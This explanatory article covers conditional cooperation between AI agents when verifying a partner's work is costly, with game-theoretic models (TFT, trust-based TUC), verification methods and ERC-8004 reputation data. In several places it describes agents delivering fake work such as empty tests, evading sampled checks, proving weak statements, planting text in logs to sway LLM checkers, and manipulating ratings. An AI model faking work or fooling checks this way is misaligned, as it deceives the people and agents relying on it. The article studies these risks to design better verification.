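# Conditional Cooperation Between AI Agents When Checking a Partner Is Costly

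## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the cost of knowing what a partner did

Conditional cooperation means cooperating with a partner only as long as the partner cooperates too. It is the standard explanation of how self-interested parties can keep up an exchange that no court or referee enforces. For example, two software agents from different companies might trade work repeatedly, with one writing code and the other writing tests for it. In each exchange, an agent can *cooperate* by delivering good work, or *defect* by delivering an imitation that looks much the same but takes less computing time.

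Suppose good work is worth 2 to the agent that receives it and costs 1 to make, while an imitation is worth nothing and costs nothing. Four payoffs follow, each with a conventional letter:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R = 1 | S = −1 |
| **Agent defects** | T = 2 | P = 0 |

Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs used here come from *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020), which models agents that must give up some of their payoff to find out what their partners did. An agent earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does: 2 instead of 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. So in a single exchange two self-interested agents both defect and earn 0, although each would have earned 1 if both had cooperated.

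### What repetition changes

In the repeated game, the same two agents play another round with probability w after each round, so they play r = 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. With w = 0.98, r is 50. An agent can now base its next action on what its partner did before. The best-known rule for doing this is Tit-for-Tat (TFT), which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. TFT won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Its two simpler rivals are AllC, which always cooperates, and AllD, which always defects, whatever the partner does.

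Against a TFT player, an agent that always defects earns 2 in the first round and 0 from then on. An agent that always cooperates earns 1 every round, or 50 over the expected length of the game. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains an extra 1 in the round where it defects. If there is another round, which happens with probability w, TFT defects back and the agent gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Defecting once therefore raises the agent's expected total only if 1 > 2w, or w < 1/2. The same condition applies to defecting forever. Since w = 0.98 is far above one half, the agent does worse either way, and two TFT players are in *equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

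### Putting a price on the check

All of this assumes that an agent playing TFT knows whether its partner cooperated. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the usual assumption that an agent who sees its partner's action can tell instantly and at no cost whether it was cooperative. This is false for the agent that has just received a set of tests. It has the files, but it does not know whether they test anything until it spends time or money checking them.

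Let ε be the cost of one such check, in the same units as the payoffs, and let ε = 0.25. A TFT player needs a check every round. AllC and AllD never need one. Over 50 expected rounds, the average payoffs per round to the strategy named on the left are:

| | Against AllC | Against TFT | Against AllD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **TFT** | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| **AllD** | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |

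Two TFT players now earn 0.75 each per round instead of 1. A single AllC player among them earns the full 1, because every TFT partner cooperates with it and it loses no payoff to checking. AllC is a free-rider because it cooperates but does none of the checking that keeps defectors out.

The payoff lost to checking lets defectors in indirectly, through AllC players. In a population of TFT players, an AllD player earns 0.04 a round against their 0.75, and would come out ahead only if ε exceeded 0.96, nearly the whole value of cooperating. But if a fraction a of an otherwise TFT population plays AllC, a newly arrived AllD player earns 2a + 0.04(1 − a). Once a passes about 49%, that exceeds the AllC players' payoff of 1, and the defector earns more than anyone else in the population. The AllC players then decline first, because AllD gets 2 from each exchange with them and leaves them with −1.

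Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) point out in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that AllC can still become common by luck even when TFT costs nothing, because AllC and TFT players earn exactly the same when they play only among themselves. If TFT has a cost, AllC players earn more in such a group, so selection consistently favors AllC over TFT.

The cost of checking also makes it harder for cooperation to recover once everyone defects. A lone TFT player among defectors loses 1 in the first round of each game and then pays for checks that only reveal more defection. TFT players can make up these losses by playing one another, but only if there are enough of them. They out-earn AllD once they make up about 2% of the population if checks are free, but about 28% if ε = 0.25.

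### Strategies that spread by being copied

Claims that one strategy "spreads" among others come from evolutionary game theory, in which agents do not work out their best moves. Each agent in the population starts with a strategy and plays the repeated game with the others. An agent then compares its average payoff with another agent's and may copy that agent's strategy, and is more likely to do so if the other earned more. Occasionally an agent switches to a random strategy, which modellers call mutation. In the biological version, agents reproduce instead of being imitated, but the mathematics is similar.

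Han and colleagues use a copying rule in which an agent with payoff f₁ adopts the strategy of an agent with payoff f₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))), where β sets how much payoffs matter. They use β = 0.1, so when a TFT player compares itself with an AllC player that earns 0.25 more, it switches to AllC with probability 50.6%. This small bias adds up over many comparisons. In a population of 100, AllC spreads from one player to the other 99, all playing TFT, with probability 2.7%, compared with 1% if checks were free and only chance decided. One AllD player among 99 AllC players takes over with probability 9.7%.

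In their classic study, *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) put AllC, AllD and TFT into a finite population with mutation and subtracted a small cost from TFT's payoff because it is the more complicated strategy. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, built on this set-up and give its payoffs as T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1. A match lasts ten rounds, and TFT players incur their cost once per match.

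Imhof and colleagues found that the population cycles from AllD to TFT to AllC and back to AllD. Its long-run average can be entirely TFT. This is surprising because AllD is the only *strict* equilibrium of the three, meaning that any agent that leaves it while its partners stay ends up worse off.

The payoffs suggest why the population leaves defection fairly fast but leaves TFT only gradually. Two TFT players each earn 30 in a match, minus the small cost of checking, while two defectors each earn 10. Against a defector, TFT earns 9.1 minus the cost, which is not much less than the 10 a defector would earn in its place. If the cost is close to zero, a cluster of TFT players making up about 5% of the population is enough to out-earn AllD, and in a finite population a cluster of that size will eventually form by chance. The shift from TFT to AllC is slow because an AllC player's only advantage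 is avoiding the small cost of checking.

That is good news for cooperation when checks are cheap, and it would be a mistake to carry it over to expensive ones. A one-off charge on a match worth 30 is a different thing from a quarter of the gain from cooperation paid every round, which over 50 rounds comes to 12.5 out of 50. The copying rule of Han and colleagues makes it possible to see how much this matters. Applied to AllC, AllD and TFT alone, with the running payoffs, 100 agents and very rare mutation, it gives the following shares of time that the population spends at each strategy:

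| Cost of a check (ε) | TFT | AllC | AllD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 8% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 7% | 67% |

At ε = 0.25, the shares of TFT and AllD have nearly swapped. The population still goes through the same cycle, but it now spends longer in defection. In the full model of Han and colleagues, which adds strategies that check less over time, TFT's share also falls sharply as ε rises, and at high costs the population mostly defects.

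Population size also matters. Toupo and colleagues studied an infinitely large population, where chance plays no part, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a game that never ends. With free checks and no mutation, AllD almost always dies out, leaving a mixture of TFT and AllC. With any positive checking cost, still without mutation, AllD takes over and cooperation disappears. Mutation can restore some cooperation. Even if it only turns one strategy into one other, such as TFT into AllC, the population can settle into a permanent cycle with a good deal of cooperation, but only for certain combinations of cost and mutation rate. Bladon and colleagues found that random fluctuations keep finite populations cycling between cooperation and defection under conditions where an infinite population would reach a steady state.

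### Equilibrium analysis

Classical game theory studies the same game by assuming two players who understand it and looking for equilibria, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. It doesn't explain how the players came to their strategies or how long they will keep them. Often it doesn't narrow down the possible outcomes much either. The folk theorem shows that when a game is likely enough to continue, almost any level of cooperation between none and full can occur in equilibrium.

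Equilibrium analysis is much stricter than evolutionary modelling about what counts as a weakness. An equilibrium has to hold up against every possible change of strategy by a single player, including changes that no agent in any population has yet tried. An evolutionary model tests strategies only against the others that the modeller included, so its forecast can change when someone adds a new one. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* offers principles for choosing the strategies, beginning with the requirement that they be unbiased and computationally equivalent.

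Equilibrium analysis and evolutionary analysis can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts. With a small cost of checking, equilibrium analysis favours AllD, while the finite population of Imhof and colleagues can spend almost all its time at TFT. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. An engineer who wants to know what a crowd of imitating agents will mostly do needs the evolutionary analysis, though equilibrium is the safer standard if the worry is a single capable agent that looks for any profitable way to deviate.

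Two TFT players are in equilibrium when checks are free, but not when ε is positive, because either could stop checking, go on cooperating and save the cost of the checks. Two AllC players aren't in equilibrium either, because each would gain by defecting, while two AllD players are in equilibrium whatever the value of ε. For cooperation to be an equilibrium when ε is positive, the agents need a strategy other than these three, such as one that checks only in some rounds, and a reason to check even when they expect their partner to pass.

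## What checking a software agent's action involves

An agent that runs the tests its partner delivered and sees them all pass learns very little about the tests' quality, because empty tests would also pass. Perret and colleagues give the similar example of an online buyer who has the goods but cannot easily tell whether they are fakes.

Checking a delivery can take more effort when software is involved than it does between people in a shop. Han and colleagues point out that internet trade separates the parties in space and time, that artificial agents are less able than people to explain their actions, and that a designer may build an agent to hide information its user would want. Language models can also imitate real work quickly, for example by writing a thousand empty tests with sensible names in a few minutes.

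### Checks, forecasts and identity

Checking what a partner has done is different from predicting what it will do next, though agents often use past actions to make predictions. A partner that has delivered good work forty times can still deliver an imitation of it the next time. An agent can also sometimes predict a partner's action with no record at all, for example by running a copy of the partner's program. TFT makes no predictions and needs only the partner's last action.

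An agent checking a partner's action also needs to know who took it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include more than a name or wallet address. It should link the agent's operator, its model or software version, the tasks it may perform and evidence of its past behavior. In practice, an identity often leaves some of these out. A developer in the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain, objected that an agent's signature does not cover the language model behind it. An operator could therefore replace a good model with a cheaper one while keeping the same name and record.

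The protocols that agents from different companies use to find and hire one another mostly treat these matters separately. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol addresses which agent should handle a task, while ERC-8004 addresses which agents can be trusted. *InterSAGE* (2026) has separate layers for identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries: an Identity Registry, a Reputation Registry for client feedback, and a Validation Registry for independent checks of an agent's work.

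Only the Validation Registry is for checks in the sense meant here, and nobody seems to have put it into use. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no live version of it on the three blockchains they studied up to May 13, 2026. By then, the other two registries had accumulated more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 feedback records.

Some arrangements build confidence in a partner without revealing what it did. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites Hu and Rong's list of six kinds of trust between agents, which includes stake and constraint. An agent that has put down a deposit has less reason to defect, and one that cannot reach anything valuable has fewer opportunities to.

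Checks are also sometimes wrong. A check can pass a defection (a *missed defection*) or fail a cooperative action (a *false alarm*).

### Redoing the work, or part of it

The most direct check is to do the job again and compare the results. This costs about as much as the job itself. In the running example, that is 1 per round, which equals the whole gain from mutual cooperation. With the example's value of ε = 0.25, an agent could redo a quarter of the work.

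The agent can have another agent redo the work, though someone still has to pay for the second run. De Rossi and colleagues propose that the agent that did the job publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the underlying data changes. The hash covers everything needed to run the job again, including the input and the output. A third agent, the validator, reruns the job and posts a score from 0 to 100. Validators can put up money that they lose if they cheat, under rules that the proposal leaves to each validation service.

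A matching rerun shows that the stated job produces the stated output. If the partner used a poor model and declared it, the rerun will still match, even though the work is poor. A language model can also give two different answers to the same request, so a validator that accepts only identical outputs will reject good work. Accepting "similar" outputs instead can let imitations pass.

Sampling is much cheaper. Suppose the partner delivers 10,000 tests and a fraction f of them is bad. To inspect one, the agent breaks the function that the test is supposed to cover and sees whether the test fails. A randomly chosen test is good with probability 1 − f, so k of them are all good with probability (1 − f)^k, and the agent finds at least one bad one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f = 10% and k = 22, this is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. (The formula is very slightly pessimistic, because the agent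 would not draw the same test twice.)

If inspecting a test costs as much as writing it, 22 inspections cost 0.0022, less than a hundredth of the running ε. A batch ten times as large would need the same 22. What drives the cost is how small a fraction of bad items the agent wants to catch:

| Share of the batch that is bad | What the partner saves | Chance that 22 inspections find a bad item | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
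|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | over 99.9% | 4 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 68% | 45 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 20% | 230 |

A partner that fakes 1% of the batch will probably go undetected, but it saves only 0.01 by doing so. Sampling therefore works well for ordinary work, since it misses mainly the defections that matter least. It is inadequate if a single bad item can do great harm, as one hidden back door in 10,000 functions could.

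The calculation also assumes that each inspection is reliable and that the partner cannot predict which items the agent will inspect. If an inspection recognizes only half of the bad items, the 5% row of the table applies instead of the 10% row. Predictability is worse, because a partner that knows which items the agent will inspect can do those properly and fake the rest.

### Logs and signed records

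A log is a step-by-step record of what an agent did, including the commands it ran, the files it opened and the services it called. A checker can learn things from the log that the finished product does not show, for instance that the partner never ran its tests against faulty code. The effort this takes depends on the length of the log and how much skill is needed to read it.

The partner usually writes the log, and an agent that will fake the work can also fake the record or leave steps out. Records held by other parties are harder to tamper with. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests linking a claim of payment to a blockchain transaction, and a claim of service to a signed delivery receipt. The receipt shows that something arrived, but not whether it was good work or an imitation. If a language model reads the log, text that the partner planted there may sway it. *Trust Without Trusting* cites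 a warning by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues about leaving a language model in sole charge of security procedures, which supports using checks that don't depend on the model.

With attestation, the hardware produces the record. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor. It takes a fingerprint of the program it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that the machine's owner cannot read. Another agent can verify the signature in a fraction of a second and so learn that a particular program ran on genuine hardware.

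Finding out whether that program does good work is a separate task and accounts for most of the cost. Someone has to examine each version of the program once, and all its users can share the expense. The record can still be misleading if the program passes each job to a language model elsewhere, because the fingerprint covers the program but not the model. The objection from the ERC-8004 discussion then applies again. The record can also be misleading if an attacker extracts the signing key, which can be used to produce valid signatures for programs that never ran.

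Xiong and colleagues mention that validators can also use a cryptographic proof that a specific model produced a specific output. This proof needs no special hardware but takes much more computation to create. De Rossi and colleagues want the method to be stronger when more value is at risk, so a medical diagnosis would get a stronger check than a pizza order.

### Proofs that are easier to check than to find

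Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes a few seconds. Machine-checkable proofs are also easier to check than to find. The prover may search for a long time, but a simple program called a proof checker can verify each small step of the result. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it does no harm if a language model writes nonsense during the search, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. The checker is small enough for people to verify.

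Such a proof can be very long and still be practical to check. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote a version of 13 million lines in 11 days. No person has to read those lines to know that the proof is valid, because a computer can check them.

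For software, proofs of this kind used to take too much work to be practical in almost any exchange between agents. Proving that a program has a stated property, known as formal verification, has historically taken years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In that project, published in October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that tests software by feeding programs large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes, a method called fuzzing.

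Fuzzing is a form of sampling, so the project allows a direct comparison between sampling and proof. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how Claude's team converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB would make the program fail, which is more inputs than testing could cover. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. The proofs take up about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

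An agent that receives a library with such a proof can run the checker instead of testing the library for crashes, but it still has to find out what the proof covers. The guarantees apply to 239 entry points and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program can satisfy all of these guarantees and still return wrong answers. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying exactly what the program should do and modeling the system correctly.

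A partner's one good way to cheat is then to prove something true but unimportant. If it writes both the statement and the proof, it can choose a statement so weak that an imitation of the real work satisfies it. The receiving agent can prevent this by choosing the statement before the work begins. That works for a statement like "this program never reads memory outside its own", but it's not obvious what statement would show that a market analysis is good or that a set of tests is thorough.

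A proof also shifts part of the cost of checking to the agent that does the work. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the cost of good work and reduces ε from 0.25 to 0.01. Two TFT players would then each earn 0.89 per round instead of 0.75. They would be worse off if the proof cost more than the 0.24 it saves in checking, as it probably did for most software until very recently.

### Reports from other agents

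An agent can also consult a reputation score based on what others found when they dealt with the partner. Looking up a score takes almost no effort, and if a hundred clients share the results of their checks, each can do fewer. But because the score describes past work for other clients, it can only help predict whether today's delivery is good, not confirm it.

The reports themselves need checking. Perret and colleagues note that buyers can need considerable time to tell genuine reviews from fake ones, and that language models may make this harder by producing plausible reviews automatically. ERC-8004's Reputation Registry is an extreme case. Xiong and colleagues collected its feedback records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registry's launch in early 2026 until mid-May. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of the records included neither a proof of payment nor a link to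 a task, so a reader could not tell whether the reviewer had ever hired the agent.

The rules allowed this. In the August 2025 draft by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent that accepted a task authorized the client to give feedback. In the deployed version, any account can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorized operators, and the owner can get around this by opening a new account. The draft's rule also had a weakness, because it let agents influence who reviewed them.

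A single rating can also change an agent's average a lot. An attacker can shift the mean of n ratings from m to a target τ by submitting one rating of (n + 1)τ − nm, and the registry accepts values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, which one rating of about −155,000 would have brought to 0. Capping ratings at 100 would not help much, because the median agent needs only one more rating of 100 to pass a threshold of 90. The median rating would be harder to manipulate than the mean, since an attacker would need to control about half of the records.

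The median price of a feedback record was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. On Base, the median agent had received payments worth 259 times what it cost to manipulate its score.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for Sybil reviewers, which are many accounts controlled by one operator. They flagged accounts whose first funds could be traced to a shared source, which made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source is strong evidence of coordination but not proof for each account, because strangers can have the same funding source. Without the flagged accounts' feedback, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base would have no ratings.

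The main proposed remedy is to require every record to refer to a settled payment or a verified task. This would make fake reviews more expensive, though an operator could still hire its own agent from a second account and get most of the money back. An agent that relies on reports has to spend something to find out who wrote them, so ε should include that cost as well as the cost of inspecting the work.

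### How errors affect conditional cooperation

Han and colleagues assume that an agent that puts enough resources into a check always learns the truth. Real checks can raise false alarms or miss defections, and reducing one error increases the other. Suppose that each inspection in the sampling example recognizes every bad item but also wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. If the agent inspects 22 items and treats even one rejection as a defection, it will raise a false alarm on 36% of batches with no bad items and miss 6% of batches in which a tenth of the items are bad. If it waits for two rejections, false alarms fall to 7% but missed defections rise to 25%.

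TFT can tolerate many missed defections in a long game. Let m be the probability that a check misses a defection. Against a TFT player that checks every round, a partner that always defects earns 2 in the first round and an average of 2m in each of the other 49. A partner that always cooperates earns 50 in total, so always defecting earns more only if m exceeds 49%. This assumes that misses are random, but a capable partner will look for a kind of imitation that the check cannot recognize. If it finds one, the check will miss that imitation every time, even if its average miss rate is low.

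False alarms do more damage at low rates. If each check between two TFT players has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 63% of their 50-round games will include one that affects play. The player that gets the false alarm defects in the next round, its partner defects in response a round later, and they keep alternating defections. Each then averages 0.5 per round before subtracting the cost of checking, half of what each earned while both cooperated.

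When a partner is reliable, most alarms may be false. If a partner defects in 2% of rounds, and the check misses 10% of defections and wrongly fails 5% of good work, only 27% of alarms are real defections. If the agent ran a second, independent check with the same error rates after each alarm, 87% of the alarms it confirmed would be real. The agent would need this second check in fewer than 7% of rounds, so at ε = 0.25 it would add less than 0.02 per round to the cost of checking.

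## Strategies that check less once a partner has a good record

A TFT player checks its partner every round, no matter how long the partner has been delivering good work. Han and colleagues designed a strategy called TUC, the trust-based cooperator, that uses the partner's record to check less often.

A TUC player starts by playing TFT and checking every round. It keeps a tally of its partner's observed cooperative moves minus defections. Once the tally reaches a trust threshold θ, the player cooperates without waiting to see what its partner did, and checks each round only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to TFT and checks every round for the rest of the game. In the running example, θ = 3 and p = 0.25.

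Two TUC players cooperate throughout, so the only thing that separates their payoff from the full R = 1 is the checking. Each makes 3 checks in the first three rounds and an average of 0.25 × 47 = 11.75 in the other 47, or 14.75 in all. The payoff per round is

R − ε[θ + p(r − θ)]/r = 1 − 0.25 × 14.75/50 ≈ 0.926,

compared with 0.75 for two TFT players. TUC saves about 70% of what TFT spends on checks, whatever a check costs. If ε were 0.5, two TUC players would earn 0.85 each per round and two TFT players 0.50.

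Against AllD, TUC averages −0.27 per round, exactly as TFT does, because the tally never rises above zero and the TUC player never relaxes.

TUC also reduces the free-rider problem. An AllC player earns 0.25 more per round than the TFT players around it, but only 0.074 more than TUC players. Because AllC still earns more in both cases, neither two TFT players nor two TUC players are in equilibrium.

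### Trust as reduced checking

Han and colleagues, and later Perret and colleagues, define trust as checking a partner less because it has a good record, which is what a TUC player does after the threshold. Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction*, connect this to the everyday idea that people who trust someone no longer need to check up on them.

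Researchers have usually defined trust differently. Perret and colleagues describe two older approaches. One treats a cooperative choice in a game as a sign of trust. They object that this merges a possible cause of cooperation with cooperation itself, so it can't show whether trust increases cooperation. The other treats trust as a state of mind, such as seeing the other party as benevolent, which is hard to observe in a person and, at present, in a language model. Han and colleagues had still described trust in a footnote as a belief about what the other party will do, although their calculations don't depend on this definition.

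The Trust Game shows why the first approach causes problems. In the version that *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) made famous, one player decides how much money to send to an anonymous second player. The experimenter triples the amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. The two play only once. A purely self-interested second player would keep everything, so a self-interested first player who expected this would send nothing. According to *Reciprocal Motives*, 28 of the 32 first players sent more than $1, and 11 of those 28 got back more than they had sent.

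Researchers commonly use the amount sent to measure the first player's trust. Sending money is also the cooperative act in this game, so the amount measures cooperation as well. *Reciprocal Motives* points out that it may also measure generosity, since some people may send money without expecting any back. Because Berg and colleagues deliberately ruled out reputation, the first player has no record to consult and no later action to adjust.

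If trust is defined as reduced checking, it can vary independently of cooperation. A pair of TFT players and a pair of TUC players both cooperate in every round, but the TFT players never trust each other, while the TUC players do from the fourth round on.

An experiment suggests that people can rely on a partner without always checking what the partner did. In *Trust, but verify?* (2017), Goeschl and Jarke had 152 people play a repeated trust game in which some had to pay to learn what their partner had done. These players relied on their partners as much as players who could see everything for free, but they bought much less information, and mainly in the early rounds. Perret and colleagues compare this pattern to TUC. However, the game had a fixed end, so information bought early was useful for more of the remaining rounds. Players may have checked early and then stopped for that reason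 alone, whatever their partner's record.

Counting checks can also mislead, because AllD players never check but always defect, so their lack of checking isn't a sign of trust. In their model, Perret and colleagues therefore count only conditional strategies that reduce their checking. Someone observing a real agent would have to look for the same pattern: frequent checks at first, fewer after a run of good results, and continued cooperation.

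### Five strategies in competition

To test whether TUC would spread, Han and colleagues put it into a population of 100 agents with AllC, AllD, TFT and TUD (the trust-based defector). TUD cooperates until it reaches the trust threshold and then always defects. Agents copy one another under the rule described earlier, with β = 0.1.

Mutations are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next one appears. The population therefore spends nearly all its time with everyone playing the same strategy. What matters is how likely one newcomer is to replace the other 99. If Δ(k) is the newcomers' average payoff minus the residents' when there are k newcomers, that probability is

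ρ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp(−β[Δ(1) + … + Δ(i)])), with i running from 1 to 99.

When payoffs are equal, each of the 99 terms in the sum is 1 and ρ is 1%. At ε = 0.25, a single TUC player takes over a TFT population with probability 2.1%, compared with 0.4% for a single TFT player in a TUC population. TUC is only slightly better than TFT at taking over a population of defectors (1.2% compared with 1.1%). Its larger advantage is that it is harder to displace. AllC takes over from TUC with probability 1.4%, about half its chance against TFT, so a TUC population lasts about two and a half times as long as a TFT population.

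Combining these probabilities for every pair of strategies gives the share of time the population spends at each strategy. The last two columns show how often agents cooperate, first with all five strategies available and then with only AllC, AllD and TFT.

| ε | TUC | TFT | AllC | AllD | TUD | Cooperation, five strategies | Cooperation, three strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 40% | 4% | 8% | 9% | 83% | 73% |
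| 0.1 | 43% | 26% | 4% | 14% | 13% | 74% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 12% | 5% | 27% | 17% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 3% | 3% | 58% | 15% | 28% | 9% |

Han and colleagues found that TUC is the most common strategy when a check costs between 0 and about 0.3. When checks are free, TUC and TFT do about equally well, because checking less saves nothing. As the cost rises, TFT quickly becomes less common and TUC replaces much of it. Above about 0.3, AllD is the most common strategy.

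Adding TUC and TUD increases cooperation at every cost in the table, even though it reduces the share of strategies that cooperate from two of three to three of five. If payoffs had no influence and agents copied at random, adding them would have lowered cooperation from about 67% to about 60%.

Han and colleagues report similar results for values of β from 0.05 to 1. With a higher β, TUC does well only at lower checking costs.

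AllD wins at ε = 0.5, even though two TUC players still earn 0.85 per round and two defectors earn nothing, because TUC players, like TFT players, struggle to spread when most players are defectors. A TUC player loses 0.52 per round against a defector, so TUC players out-earn AllD only if they make up at least 39% of the population, compared with 2% if ε were 0.

### Longer games and larger stakes

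TUC does better in longer games. One reason is that the first three rounds, when it checks every time, are a smaller part of the game. This effect is modest. With a cooperative partner, a TUC player checks in 36% of rounds when r = 20, 29.5% when r = 50 and 27% when r = 100. The larger benefit is that many rounds of cooperation can offset what TUC players lose to defectors, either at the start of a game or just after the threshold.

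Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by multiplying all four payoffs by a factor γ while keeping the cost of a check at 0.25. At γ = 0.1, mutual cooperation is worth only 0.1 per round. In a 20-round game, two TFT players each lose 0.15 per round, and two TUC players each earn about 0.009. Players gain almost nothing by cooperating conditionally, and AllD is the most common strategy.

Cooperation declines again when the stakes are very high and games are short. At γ = 1,000 and r = 20, TUC almost disappears and TUD is by far the most common strategy. Han and colleagues explain that a single successful defection is then worth so much that a short game leaves too few rounds to recover from it. TUC can remain the most common strategy at high stakes if the game is long enough. They conclude that TUC does best when the stakes are intermediate and the game is long.

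TFT players don't do well in short games at these stakes either, even though they check every round and can easily afford to. Part of the explanation is the copying rule, so these results don't show that an agent should stop checking or trusting partners once a lot of money is involved. A lone TFT player among defectors loses 1,000 in its first round, or 50 per round over a 20-round game. With β still at 0.1, a defector would copy it with a probability below 1%, compared with about 49% at ordinary stakes. Small groups of conditional cooperators therefore hardly ever form by luck. An agent that could work out the benefits of cooperating, or agree on them with its partner, would not depend on that luck.

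Adding TUC and TUD increased cooperation under every combination of stakes and game length that Han and colleagues tried. At high stakes and r = 20, this is a weak success because it comes from TUD players, who cooperate for three rounds and then defect. If everyone plays TUD, agents cooperate in 15% of rounds.

### Snowdrift and Stag Hunt

Many interactions between agents are not Prisoner's Dilemmas. Perret and colleagues kept R = 1 and P = 0 and varied the other two payoffs, which produced two other well-known games.

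In a *Snowdrift* game, T > R > S > P. Suppose two agents depend on the same broken software library and either could repair it. Each would prefer the other to do the work, but would rather do it alone than leave the library broken. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does best by defecting if its partner cooperates, but in Snowdrift it does best by cooperating if its partner defects.

In a *Stag Hunt*, R > T > P > S. For example, two agents might win a large contract only by working on it together, while each could take small jobs alone. An agent that takes small jobs earns more if the other isn't competing for them, but less than if both had worked on the contract. Neither agent gains by cheating a partner that cooperates, but each risks working on the contract while its partner takes small jobs.

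TUC was common in all three games over a broad range of checking costs. AllC was also common in Snowdrift and Stag Hunt, but it was almost absent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where most of the cooperation came from agents that check. Adding the trust-based strategies raised cooperation most when the temptation T was high. It had a limited effect in Snowdrift, and it did not seem to increase cooperation in Stag Hunt, even though many agents used TUC.

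Perret and colleagues explain that in a Stag Hunt, agents need conditional strategies to start cooperating but not to keep cooperating. For example, suppose T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, with ε = 0.25 and 50 rounds as before. If everyone else plays AllD, AllC players out-earn AllD only when they make up more than half of the population, while TFT players need to make up only 26%. Once most agents cooperate, AllC earns close to 1 per round and AllD only about 0.5. AllC players can then replace the TFT players without AllD coming back, which it would in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

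TUC could make it easier for cooperation to start in a Stag Hunt, but TFT already does this almost as well. With these payoffs, TUC players need to make up 22% of the population, compared with 26% for TFT players. TUC mainly helps by reducing checking over a long period, and a Stag Hunt population that already cooperates doesn't need to check.

Perret and colleagues found the same thing for TFT alone. Raising ε from 0 to 0.25 almost eliminated TFT in many Stag Hunts, but this reduced cooperation less there than in the other games, because nearly all the cooperation came from AllC. They conclude that lowering the cost of checking would help less in coordination problems like the Stag Hunt than in stricter dilemmas. Their Stag Hunt result depends on agents never defecting by mistake. When agents sometimes do, the trust-based strategies increase cooperation in that game too.

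### What the threshold adds

A simpler strategy, a "spot-checker", would skip the threshold and check at rate p from the first round. If it found a defection, it would switch to TFT, as TUC does. With a cooperative partner, it would make 12.5 checks per game, compared with 14.75 for TUC. It would earn 0.938 per round, compared with 0.926 for TUC, a difference of only 0.56 over the whole game.

A spot-checker loses more against AllD than a TUC player does. It takes four rounds on average to discover the first defection, and it cooperates in all of them. It loses 4 to the defector instead of 1 but saves 0.75 by not checking in three of those rounds, so it ends the game 2.25 worse off. The defector earns 8 instead of 2.

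Without the threshold, a spot-checker gets 2.25 less in each game with an AllD player and 0.56 more in each game with a cooperator, so it does better overall if fewer than 20% of its partners play AllD. The threshold is therefore worth having where defectors are common, including when cooperation is just getting started, but agents in a population that already cooperates would do slightly better without it. To do better than AllD players, spot-checkers would have to make up 29% of the population, compared with 28% for TFT players and 23% for TUC players.

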